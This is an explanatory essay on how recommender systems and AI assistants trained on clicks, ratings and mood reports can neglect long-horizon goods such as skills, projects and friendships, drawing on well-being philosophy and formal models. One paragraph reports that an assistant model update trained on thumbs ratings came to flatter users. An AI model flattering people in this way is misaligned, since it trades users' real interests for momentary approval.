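# Optimizing momentary well-being metrics at the expense of long-horizon life goods

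## Momentary signals and goods that take years

Recommender systems select which posts, videos, songs or products a person sees. AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, are programs that answer in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks. Companies tune both by optimization, in which engineers pick a quantity they can measure and adjust the software until it rises. That quantity usually comes from momentary signals, which are data about a user collected during or soon after an interaction, such as a click, a rating or a report of mood.

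Many of the things people care about are long-horizon goods, meaning that they are good for a person and take months or years to come about. Examples include mastering a language, writing a serious book, and building a friendship that survives a quarrel. A system can raise its momentary score while helping with these goods, hindering them, or leaving them unaffected, and the score alone does not show which.

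### How a recommender ranks

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) is a synthesis by 21 authors, including staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. It describes a simplified design that many commercial recommender systems share. Moderators and software first remove items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast filter cuts the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate. A last pass reorders the list so that, for instance, ten videos on the same topic do not appear in a row.

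The scoring step does most of the personalizing. For each candidate the model estimates the probability that this user will react in each of several ways, multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(repost) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like then counted for half a repost and a reply for 27 reposts. In an invented example, a clear explanation of Finnish grammar has a 20% chance of a like from a given user, a 3% chance of a repost and a 0.1% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.027, or 0.157. A post sneering at people who learn languages from apps has only a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a repost, but a 0.5% chance of a reply,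 because people argue with it. Its score is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135, or 0.205, so it ranks higher in the feed.

X, Twitter's successor, released newer code in 2026. The marketing news site PPC Land lists the fifteen user reactions the code predicts. Eleven are positive, including likes, replies, clicks, follows and dwell time (how long the user stays on the post). The other four are negative: "not interested," block, mute and report. According to X, the final score is again a weighted combination of these predictions. All fifteen reactions are things a user does while the post is on the screen.

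Engagement usually means recorded use of a product, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Stray and colleagues define it as behavior "thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders." It is therefore a proxy, something companies measure or optimize in place of what matters. The people who build recommenders know this, and many also use other evidence. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube runs satisfaction surveys. Few users are asked, so engineers train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

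### How preference training shapes an assistant

An assistant starts as a language model that continues text. The company then applies preference training, which *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) outlines. The model produces several responses to the same request, a rater marks the one they prefer, and training makes responses like that one more likely. Usually, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices. It then scores far more responses than raters could read, and training favors those with higher scores.

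Because the rater sees only the text, a rater comparing two sets of comments on a draft chapter can tell which is clearer or kinder, but not which would have led to a finished book. Anderson and colleagues think the method works well where success is visible immediately, as with a summary or a piece of code. They object to its use for the relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals that people now bring to assistants, where the answer someone wants to hear often differs from the one that serves them best.

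Companies also collect signals from people using the finished product. In May 2025 OpenAI described testing new models on a small share of users and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side responses, and patterns of use. An update that April had also used the thumbs ratings as an extra reward in training. The resulting model flattered people, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

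The table gives the common momentary signals and roughly how soon each one arrives.

| Signal | Where companies use it | Arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Click, like, skip | Feeds | Within seconds |
| Dwell time, watch time | Feeds | When the user moves on |
| Reply, repost, follow, block, report | Feeds | Within minutes |
| Answer to a short survey about a post or video | Feeds | Minutes to days later |
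| Rater's choice between two responses | Assistants | Within minutes, before anyone has acted on the advice |
| Thumbs up or down | Assistants | Within seconds or minutes |
| Length of a session, return the next day | Both | Minutes to days later |
| Report of mood | Research systems and some specialized apps | At once, up to several times a day |

### Asking people how they feel

Experience sampling, the last row of the table, looks like a solution. It means asking people at intervals during the day how they feel at that moment. Suzanne Prescott developed the method in doctoral work at the University of Chicago, with help from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. A clinical trial, *Putting a Hold on the Downward Spiral of Paranoia*, used a typical protocol. For six days, participants wore a wristwatch that beeped at an unpredictable moment in each of ten 90-minute blocks between 7:30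 a.m. and 10:30 p.m. After each beep they filled in a form about their emotions, thoughts and surroundings, using seven-point scales. This protocol produces up to sixty readings per person.

The beeps prompt people to report their feelings in the moment, which avoids relying on memory. *Measuring affect dynamics* explains that people who look back on an emotional experience give too much weight to its most intense and final moments, and that their general reports of mood shift with what is on their mind. *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* describes momentary reports as a sample of the "experiencing self," the self that lives through short moments without reflecting on them much.

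Mood reports appeal to people who build feeds because they measure how a person feels, which clicks do not. A click records what someone did with the product, and people often do things they do not endorse. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) points out that many people report watching more television than they approve of in retrospect. A mood report can be collected hours after someone last used the app, so it might detect a product that is fun at the time but leaves people feeling stale later in the day. Mood reports can also be collected quickly and often, which makes them suitable for training.

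Working systems already use mood in this way or nearly so. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) covers a feature of the music service Deezer that builds playlists around six moods for the user to choose from, and a tool for online learners that adapts to whether their mood is positive, stable or negative. Those systems use mood as an input, whereas *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020) used a self-report as the reward. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well an attempt to manage an emotion had worked, the researchers turned each rating into a success or a failure, and an algorithm used the results to work out which of ten strategies to suggest in which circumstances. The researchers had restricted the ten to frequently used strategies that most people consider healthy, which excluded using alcohol or drugs to change one's feelings.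 The judgment about a drink's later effects therefore came from the researchers, whatever rating it might have received that evening.

Experience sampling also has practical drawbacks. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* calls it the current gold standard for studying emotion in daily life, but notes that the interruptions are a burden, that tired participants give superficial answers, and that thinking about one's feelings several times a day may change them. These problems have led to interest in inferring mood from data that phones already collect, such as the words their owners use. Mood inferred this way is a proxy for reported mood, which is itself a proxy.

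### One person, scored each evening

Ruth, a hypothetical user, is learning Finnish because her partner's family speaks it. She is also writing a history of the port where she grew up and keeping up her friendship with a schoolmate who now lives two time zones away. One company supplies both her feed and her assistant. At nine each evening, the company prompts her on her phone to rate how she feels from 0 to 10. It trains both systems on her answer and the day's clicks and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

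Forty minutes of Finnish verbs leave Ruth feeling slow. If a feed shows her a funny video about Helsinki instead, she rates it a 7, where she would have given the verbs a 5. When she is stuck on a chapter she is writing, the assistant can ask her what the chapter is for or write it for her, and having it written feels better at the time. When her friend forgets her birthday again, the assistant can take Ruth's side or suggest that she call her friend.

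None of this does Ruth much harm on one Tuesday. Sometimes the easy choice is right, because she is tired and an evening that scores 7 is worth having. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) allows that short-term optimization need not conflict with longer-term goals, and warns only that serving one does not guarantee the other. But after two hundred such evenings, Ruth could have many good scores and still be unable to speak Finnish, with a manuscript that does not feel like hers and a friend she has stopped calling. The example shows only that the evening score could not reveal this outcome. Experiments would have to test whether real products cause it.

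Ruth's case has two separate problems. The first, the horizon problem, is that the metric stops counting before a benefit arrives. Four years later, Ruth might read a Finnish novel straight through and report a 9. A system that credits each evening's score to that day's content will attribute the 9 to whatever was on her feed that afternoon, and the score for the verbs will stay at 5. Counting over a longer period would fix this in principle, but it is hard to do in practice.

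The content problem is that a metric misses a good however long it counts, because it does not record that kind of good. Suppose the company kept Ruth's scores for forty years and added up all 14,600. The total would describe how she felt at nine o'clock, but not whether she or the assistant wrote the book, or whether her friend could still count on her. Some of these are whole-life goods, which consist in how different times of a life relate, so no single evening contains them. Stray and colleagues (2022) borrow a related test from measurement specialists called content validity, which is whether a metric captures all the relevant parts of the thing it stands for. Collecting more answers to the same question cannot fix a failure of that kind, so somebody has to ask a different question.

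Writers on the subject also mean different lengths of time by "long." Anderson and colleagues count outcomes that appear days, weeks or more after a conversation, such as less regret and steady progress toward a goal. Stray and colleagues, in their 2022 synthesis, mean months to years. A follow-up at six weeks would meet the first definition but come far too early for Ruth's novel.

### From "computational eudaemonics" to "alignment myopia"

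The ambition to do better predates most of the products concerned. *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (Rodriguez and Watkins, 2009), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposed a field of "computational eudaemonics," after the Greek word for flourishing, and concluded that the perfect life is "not an aspiration, but a well-computed path." Each recommender of the time covered one area of life, such as films, books or possible partners. Rodriguez and Watkins wanted to join such data into a public web, which then linked 89 data sets, so that algorithms could guide a person's choice of work, friends, reading and places to live. In the most ambitious version, algorithms would meet a need before the person felt it.

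The proposal aimed to support well-being over a whole life, but it planned to use data on how an individual's well-being rises and falls from moment to moment in response to particular things. It also cites the view that people flourish by actively meeting their own needs, which conflicts with the software it imagines, because that software would remove a need before the person could act on it. For example, someone who never feels the lack of Finnish is unlikely to put in the study needed to learn it.

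A 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues collected cases in which companies had changed recommenders to serve some human value. Optimizing for clicks had rewarded misleading headlines, so engineers turned to dwell time. Dwell time could not capture even a fairly simple idea like clickbait, so most large platforms trained classifiers on examples that people had labeled. The paper criticized companies for fixing one visible problem at a time and sometimes creating a new one. For example, switching from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. The paper linked this problem to a general habit of measuring short-term outcomes, and suggested showing users a summary of the past month and asking them, after some reflection, how well it matched their goals.

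The 2022 synthesis called long-term well-being "a major open problem" and divided it into three tasks: defining well-being for a given setting, measuring it in a live product, and optimizing for outcomes months or years away. It described most deployed recommenders as "myopic" because they ranked the next set of items by the user's predicted immediate response. Product teams also tracked longer-term metrics, but these were typically purchases, subscriptions and retention (whether people still use a product after a given time). Two years later, Gabriel and colleagues listed how to balance users' short-term wishes with their long-term well-being among the most important open questions in designing AI assistants.

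*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper by six Google researchers, calls this fault alignment myopia and defines it as a "narrow focus on immediate preferences, and insufficient attention to longer-term consequences." It argues that the training of assistants assumes, without examination, that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them and society over time. The paper compares the immediate benefits of AI with the possible harms of repeated use across four aspects of well-being (thinking, relationships, emotion, and identity and agency). For example, help with a task reduces mental effort now but may weaken the skill later, and a companion that always agrees relieves loneliness but may make human company feel like hard work.

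The paper reviews existing studies and reports no new experiment. Its evidence varies in strength, from a year-long study of cancer specialists to researchers' speculation about collective knowledge, which the paper presents as speculation. It does not treat training methods as the only source of the risks it lists. It proposes finding where short-term and long-term aims conflict and then striking a balance, without abandoning short-term usefulness.

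Denton and colleagues' most useful warning for builders is that when recommender platforms began to optimize for "long-term value," they mostly defined it as retention or sustained engagement. They were still measuring engagement, only over a longer period. If a company waits a year to see whether Ruth still opens the app, it will learn that she does, but it won't learn anything about her Finnish.

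## Which goods a momentary score leaves out

Collecting the same data for longer can solve the horizon problem but not the content problem, so a designer first has to work out which problem a given good poses. Two hypothetical cases show the difference, though philosophers disagree about what the second one proves.

### Two cases with numbers

Suppose someone rates each year of life from 0 to 10 and can spend the next ten years in one of two ways. They can carry on comfortably at 6, or practice something hard for a year at 4 and then enjoy the results at 8 for nine years.

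| Years counted | Carrying on at 6 | One hard year, then 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 76 |

A company that counts only the first year will steer people away from the practice. Over two years the options tie, and from the third year the practice is ahead. In general, if the practice lowers the score by d points a year for m years and then raises it by g points a year, it comes out ahead once the company counts more than m × (1 + d/g) years. If Ruth needs four hard years to learn Finnish, with the same yearly loss and gain, the company has to count more than eight. Discounting, which gives later years less weight, makes the required period longer.

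To illustrate the content problem, suppose two women, Ines and Clara, rate their mood every evening for forty years, and their ratings match on every date. Ines finished the novel she began at thirty. Clara also began a novel, but she abandoned it after several drafts and found other things to do that she enjoyed exactly as much. Their totals, averages, best years and trends are all the same, and so is the result of any other formula applied to their ratings.

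Real mood records would never match so exactly, but assuming that they do isolates the question of whether Ines's life went better for her than Clara's did for Clara. Adding up the mood scores cannot answer that question. If Ines's life did not go better, the mood record left nothing out.

### The case for adding up moments

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) formally defends judging an experience by adding up its moments. The alternative is to ask people afterwards, but there is good reason to distrust their answers. In one experiment, participants held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. Yet when asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% of the 32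 participants chose the longer one, because it had ended less badly and they therefore remembered it as less bad.

The theory therefore starts from "instant utility," which is how good or bad an experience feels as it happens. It makes three main assumptions about the total:

1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged.
2. Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
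3. Replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

From these, plus a technical condition about continuity, Kahneman and colleagues prove that the total must rank experiences by

total = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that converts each level of feeling into a value. It gives a neutral feeling zero and never gives a better feeling a lower value than a worse one. The order of feelings therefore makes no difference, and an hour at level 8 counts the same at age 20 as at age 70. The first case depends on this neutrality about time, which Kahneman and colleagues recommend partly because discounting the future favors actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms.

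The function v matters to anyone who collects ratings from 0 to 10, because adding up the raw numbers also assumes that the step from 4 to 6 is as large as the step from 6 to 8. If a year at 4 is dreadful and 8 is only slightly better than 6, the hard year might not be worth it even over ten years, and the totals of 60 and 76 would be misleading.

The argument depends mainly on the third assumption, separability. Kahneman and colleagues concede that it fails for activities. Whether a strenuous walk this afternoon is better than reading a book depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They score feelings instead, since tired legs will already affect how the walk feels. The ratings must be "sufficient statistics," meaning that they contain all the information needed to judge the episode.

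That solution works for tennis because people feel tired, but it does not help with Ines and Clara, who feel the same. Anything that makes one of their lives better than the other lies outside the ratings, and the theory assumes that nothing outside them counts. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and apply the theory only where "a separate value judgment" has already made felt experience a relevant criterion, which they say does not cover all human outcomes. Two years later, in *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) wrote that a concept of instant utility limited to pleasure and pain "will not be adequate" for assessing happiness. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, identifies separability and time neutrality as the assumptions with philosophical problems.

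### Velleman's two lives

The philosopher David Velleman attacks the adding-up itself. The argument of Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, runs roughly as follows:

1. How well someone is doing at a given moment depends on how things are at that moment. If a deprived child succeeds later in life, we might say that adulthood made up for the childhood, but not that the childhood was any less hard.
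2. Two lives can contain the same total of momentary well-being in a different order. One begins in deprivation and climbs through setbacks to success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides through disasters into a miserable old age.
3. It is reasonable to think that the upward life is the better one.
4. If a life's value were the sum of its moments, nobody could reasonably think so, because the sums are equal. So a life's value is not that sum.

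The third step only requires readers to accept that a sensible person could prefer the upward life, even if they don't prefer it themselves. Velleman doubts that this preference depends on a hidden assumption that adand miseries run deeper in adults than in children, as someone who defends adding up momentary well-being may claim. He thinks people asked to explain their preference would more likely say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. He also points out an odd consequence of adding up. A happy childhood would set a minimum below which the value of a life could not fall, and someone could know that minimum after reading only the first chapters of a biography.

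Software could distinguish the two lives by adding a bonus for an upward mood trend, although a product could then raise its score by making a user's first months miserable. The bonus would not distinguish the lives in Velleman's other cases, where the mood graphs are the same. In one case, a politician's years of toil end either in an election victory or in a lottery win and early retirement. Both endings might raise the politician's well-being equally, but only the victory rewards the toil. In another, ten bad years of marriage lead either to happiness with the same spouse, as the relationship matures, or to divorce and an equally happy second marriage. The two lives go equally well day by day, but the bad years become the foundation of the lasting marriage, while the person who remarries regards them as a dead loss.

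Velleman prefers a life in which the effort put into a first marriage pays off to one in which the person divorces and starts afresh with somebody else, even if the person wanted both outcomes equally. He supposes that the person had wanted the fresh start just as strongly but had never acted on that desire. Each ending then fulfills one desire and frustrates the other, so a frustrated desire can't explain his preference. He concludes that what matters is living out "a story of efforts rewarded rather than efforts wasted." On this view, the value of a life can't be calculated from amounts of momentary well-being, even if their order is taken into account, and some bad turns may be too bad for any amount of pleasure to offset.

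If the assistant writes the last six chapters of Ruth's history of the port, it ends her struggle much as the lottery ends the politician's. She might feel as pleased that evening as if she had written them herself.

### Achievement needs a past

Velleman thinks that people have two sets of interests, one in being well off at particular moments and one in having a good life. Bramble, in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* (2018), argues that only whole lives go well or badly, and that there is no such thing as being well off at a moment, or even for a year. Few philosophers accept this, but one of the arguments for it is directly relevant to measurement.

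Many accounts of what is good for people include achievement and knowledge. Bramble imagines Momentary Earth, a world that contains exactly what Earth contains right now but exists only for an instant. Nobody there has achieved anything, because nobody has had time to cause anything. Nobody knows anything either, because nothing earlier gave rise to their beliefs. A copy of Ines would be sitting beside a copy of her novel, but she would not have written it. Bramble (2021) writes in *Précis of The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* that such goods exist even at a particular time "only in virtue of what happens at other times." If someone's well-being at a moment depends on that moment alone, which is also Velleman's first step, then achievement cannot be part of it.

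In another of Bramble's examples, Mary is forty, with a spouse, two children, a flourishing career and many friends in town. At 3:45 on a Tuesday afternoon, she is enjoying a strong espresso so much that she feels nothing else. If her well-being at that moment depends only on pleasure, it comes entirely from the coffee. An experience-sampling study that prompted her then would have recorded her enjoyment of the coffee but missed her family and career.

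The replies to Bramble mostly defend the idea that a year can go well or badly. Bramble had argued that if good periods mattered in their own right as well as good lives, we would count the same happiness twice. Bradley (2021), in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, avoids this by starting with what he calls basics, the individual things that are good or bad for someone, such as an episode of pleasure or an instance of knowledge. On the simplest version, the value of a year or a life is the sum of the basics in it. If Connie and Tatjana each have 10 units of happiness, they have 20 together, and it would be a mistake to add that 20 to the two 10s and get 40. Adding the value of a life to the values of its years would be the same mistake.

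*The Normative Significance of Temporal Well-Being* (Rosati, 2021) uses the examples of John McCain, who spent years as a prisoner of war in Hanoi, and Frederick Douglass, who was born into slavery. Nobody who cared about them would wait to hear how the rest of their lives went before calling those years bad. I think this is the strongest reply to Bramble, and it is also a reason for designers who prioritize long-term well-being not to disregard bad periods in people's lives.

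 A company cannot excuse making someone miserable for a year by pointing to the good life it expects to result.

Neither reply justifies relying on the mood score, though. Bradley allows a basic to be a state that lasts for a long time, which would allow a life's improvement over time to count. Rosati says that some goods have no substitute, and that timing affects their character. For example, a partner who met you early enough will usually know your parents, and a shared history, which a rating of one evening doesn't record, makes for a distinctive kind of relationship.

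### Can a moment include the past?

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. In the first opening case, they fully agree that the hard year is worth it and that a metric that stops after a year is wrong. In the second, they deny that the score leaves anything out. In their view, if finishing the novel never made Ines feel better than Clara, it did Ines no good, even if it benefited her readers.

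This position is consistent, but it has a price. Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, describe a scientist who thinks about the Nobel Prize with anxiety beforehand, feels numb with surprise on winning it, and is not inclined to gloat afterwards. A hedonist has to say that the prize added little to the scientist's life. Hersch and Weltman find that implausible, yet they still want to add up moments. Their view, atomism, says that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments, and that each moment's value depends on three things:

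- what the person enjoys in that moment, taken by itself
- features of the past that bear on the present, such as the work that led to a prize
- what the person expects, or could reasonably expect, of the future

Which pasts and expectations count depends on the theory of well-being combined with atomism. If the theory values achievement, Ines's breakfast at sixty is worth more to her because she has written a novel, even if she isn't thinking about it. Her lifetime total is therefore higher than Clara's. Hersch and Weltman reject Velleman's second step in the same way. If success is worth more after hardship than before it, reversing the order of a life changes its total.

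Hersch and Weltman admit that their account does not capture every intuition. It implies that an athlete's training has the same value whether or not the athlete goes on to win, provided that it could be expected to help. It also implies that if a physicist dies before completing a life's work, and a freak accident then prevents a capable student from completing it, the accident makes the physicist's life no worse. Momentary Earth raises another difficulty, since the copy of Ines eating breakfast there has no past. Hersch and Weltman say that the relation holds between two present facts, that Ines worked on the novel in the past and that she has now finished it. Much of their disagreement with their critics is over whether a fact about having worked in the past really belongs to the present.

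A designer does not have to settle that dispute, because even if the atomists are right, a moment's value and a rating taken at that moment are different things. Write the atomist's total as

lifetime value = Σ w(t), where w(t) depends on D(t), R(t) and E(t)

with D for present enjoyment, R for the relevant past and E for expectations. A mood rating estimates D. It reflects R and E only so far as they affect how the person feels. To fill in R for Ines at breakfast, somebody has to find out whether she wrote the book.

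This suggests a check for any proposed signal. The check holds fixed everything the user feels and believes at the moment of the rating, and changes only what happened earlier or what will happen later. If a good appears or disappears while the rating stays the same, the rating does not measure that good. In the case of Ines and Clara, the rating fails this check for finished novels. Hedonists can ignore the result only by holding that there was no further good to measure. A company that trains on mood alone has adopted the hedonist position, even if no one there meant to.

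In practice, mood ratings carry some information about other times. People who abandon a book often regret it, and regret lowers their ratings. Hersch, in *The Usefulness of Well-Being Temporalism*, uses this sort of overlap to defend short-term measures. Suppose that only whole lives matter, and that a hospital wants to know whether skin-to-skin contact after birth is good for babies. To measure this directly, the hospital would have to wait until the babies had lived out their lives and died. Hersch argues that measures taken along the way can stand in for the lifetime measure, as long as they do not contradict our judgments about whole lives "too often and too flagrantly." Depression is bad at the time and usually bad for a life, and a good party is usually good for both. Hersch treats exceptions, such as another cigarette or a drug-induced high, as uncommon.

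The argument is persuasive for its intended users, governments choosing among policies. Their surveys also cover more than mood, such as whether people find what they do worthwhile. A recommender, however, searches a huge pool for whatever will score highest, so it is more likely than a government to find the exceptions. A measure can therefore be right about most evenings and still be wrong about the items that a system trained on it learns to select.

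### Sorting skills, projects and relationships

Most long-horizon goods pose both problems, so using two questions to sort the parts of a good is more useful than labeling the whole.

If part of a benefit would eventually appear in the score, leaving it out is a horizon problem, and the company can keep collecting the score until it appears or try to predict it. If users would still care about part of the benefit even when it made no difference to the score, leaving it out is a content problem, and the company has to record that part separately.

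Ruth's Finnish presents a horizon problem because the verbs feel slow now and the pleasure of talking easily with her partner's family comes years later. If she would happily use a translation earpiece that made dinners with the family just as enjoyable without any Finnish, there is no content problem, because the easy evenings were all she wanted. If she wants to speak the language herself, there is a content problem too, and the company has to check what she can do without the tool. Another learner might answer differently, so a designer cannot classify "language learning" once for everybody.

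When a woman writes a book after years in an archive, capturing the book's value depends more on what is recorded than on how long the record runs. A longer record of her well-being would include the satisfaction she feels when she finishes. Who wrote the book, and whether her years in the archive led to it, would have to be recorded separately.

Ruth's awkward phone call with her friend after the forgotten birthday may lead to decades of good company, which her later ratings could reflect. But those ratings could not show whether the friend would come if Ruth were ill, because Ruth might feel secure in believing so and be mistaken. Her ratings also leave out how the friendship is going for the friend.

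| Good | Horizon problem | Content problem | What the company would have to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Practice is unpleasant before it becomes rewarding | Whether the person has the ability themselves | What they can do without the tool |
| Project | Satisfaction comes at the end | Whether the work is finished, and whose work it is | The work, and who did which parts |
| Relationship | Repairing a quarrel is uncomfortable before it helps | Whether each can rely on the other, and what they have been through together | What both people do and report over time |

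Even a company that measures the right thing has to wait for the result. If Ruth needs six years to finish her book, one that tracks finished books won't have a final result for hers until the sixth year. It will need earlier evidence to act on, and that evidence should be about the book.

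## How training on clicks and ratings favours the short term

The early evidence that companies act on is mostly clicks and ratings, which are seldom evidence of long-term benefits. Training on them can work against those benefits in several ways. People stay longer than they meant to, and they pick things they value less than the alternatives. The calculations used in training give distant benefits little or no weight, and companies prefer signals that are easy to collect. These problems are separate, so fixing one leaves the others in place.

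### Staying longer than you meant to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest finishes the bowl, the host concludes that the guest wants more and refills it, and the guest goes home having eaten too much. The host meant well but wrongly assumed that people's behavior reveals what they want.

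Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, allowing for what the impulsive self will do once it is open. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. A session then runs as follows:

1. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth V on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever the user could be doing elsewhere.
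2. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to the user but still cost W.
3. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness," a word normally used of snacks. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) more. This gives

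average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (V − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. In an invented example, V is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Average items per session | Net benefit to the user |
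|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that measures only session length will think its product is improving even as the user's benefit falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero benefit. Any further increase makes the user quit, which would baffle a company that had seen only rising usage.

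The company could also have reached fifteen items by finding content that held the reflective self's interest longer. With q at 14/15 and no moreishness, the average session is again fifteen items, but the net benefit is 7.5, so the company can't use average session length to tell this product from the one that benefits nobody.

Moreish content is sometimes also better. Suppose V rises with moreishness, p, so that V = 1.5 + 0.4p. The net benefit then climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero when p is near 0.9. Session length increases throughout, so it is a good guide to net benefit at first but a bad one later.

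Engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit even when nobody acts on impulse. Suppose a learner's time is worth 1 per video. A course of twenty videos worth 1.2 each keeps the learner longer than a course of ten worth 1.5 each, but its net benefit is 4 instead of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must either create a stronger impulse to continue or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item.

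The company in this model wants only to benefit its users, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. But the model leaves out much of what matters for long-horizon goods. It assumes that using the app today doesn't change the user tomorrow, so nobody gains a skill or forms a habit. It also assumes that the reflective self knows roughly what its time is worth. If Ruth would otherwise study Finnish, W includes the value of conversations with her partner's family years from now, which she could easily underestimate.

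### Choosing the clips over the lecture

Impulse also affects which item people pick. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recall in *Recommendation and Temptation* that one of them ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The same person eventually watched it on a fifteen-hour flight, with little else to do.

In their model, every option has two properties for a given user. Enrichment, u, is the value the user gets from it, and temptation, v, is its appeal at the moment of choice. The user takes the option with the highest score:

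choice score = L × u + (1 − L) × v

L, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The user can always do something off the platform instead, called the outside option in the model. The table gives invented numbers for a user whose L is 0.3.

| Option | Enrichment (u) | Temptation (v) | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Short clips | 2 | 7 | 5.5 |
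| Outside option: a walk | 5 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Outside option: a gambling site | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |

Suppose the outside option is the walk. If the platform offers both the lecture and the clips, the user takes the clips and gains 2. If it offers only the lecture, the user takes it and gains 8. Adding the clips therefore leaves the user 6 worse off, even though the choice was free. Conventional recommenders are built on the assumption that an extra option is harmless because people can ignore it. A system trained on the resulting click will also learn to show this user more clips.

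Showing only worthy material can also fail. If the outside option is the gambling site, a platform that offers only the lecture loses the user, who gambles and gains 1 instead of the 2 the clips would have given. A documentary with an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 5 would do better than either the lecture or the clips. It scores 5.3, so the user chooses it over the gambling site, as long as the platform does not also offer the clips.

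Anwar and colleagues prove that, if the platform knows everyone's values, the best policy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user does something else. They tested this with 1,000 simulated users. When the outside options were tempting but unenriching, recommending by predicted clicks gave users more enrichment than recommending by enrichment alone, because it kept them away from something worse. When the outside options were more enriching than the platform, click-based recommendations did harm by drawing users away from them. Their own method did best in both cases. They also used real film ratings from MovieLens, but had to simulate which films people would choose, so they have not shown that the method changes what actual viewers watch.

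Ratings might seem to solve the problem, because people have time to think when they rate something. The model allows for this by giving enrichment more weight in ratings than in choices. But how much more makes a difference:

| Weight on enrichment when rating | Lecture | Clips | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 | Lecture |
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 | Clips |

Both weights are above the 0.3 that the user applies when choosing, yet at 0.4 the clips still get the higher rating. The lecture rates higher only when the weight is above 5/11, or about 0.45. Only people who have watched the lecture can rate it, so a platform that keeps offering clips alongside it will also collect few ratings that could correct the mistake.

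Anwar and colleagues had video and film services in mind, but an assistant can create the same situation. A button that generates Ruth's next chapter gives her an extra option, and when she is tired in the evening, she may use it for a chapter she would otherwise have written herself.

### A benefit three years away

Even if everyone chose wisely, training could still undervalue slow benefits. In reinforcement learning, software adjusts its behavior to increase a total reward over time, and engineers usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, the total is

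r₀ + 0.99 × r₁ + 0.99² × r₂ + …

where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. A reward loses half its weight in 69 days. After three years, or 1,095 days, it keeps 0.99¹⁰⁹⁵, which is about 1/60,000. The software would therefore give up Ruth's first fluent conversation for a pleasure today that was one sixty-thousandth as good. At 0.999 a day, the conversation would keep about a third of its weight. An engineer who chooses between the two factors for technical convenience has also decided whether Finnish counts.

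Many systems are not trained on outcomes even 69 days ahead. When a rater compares two responses, the label comes at the end of that turn, so training gives no weight to what happens afterwards, and a later benefit counts only if the rater foresaw it.

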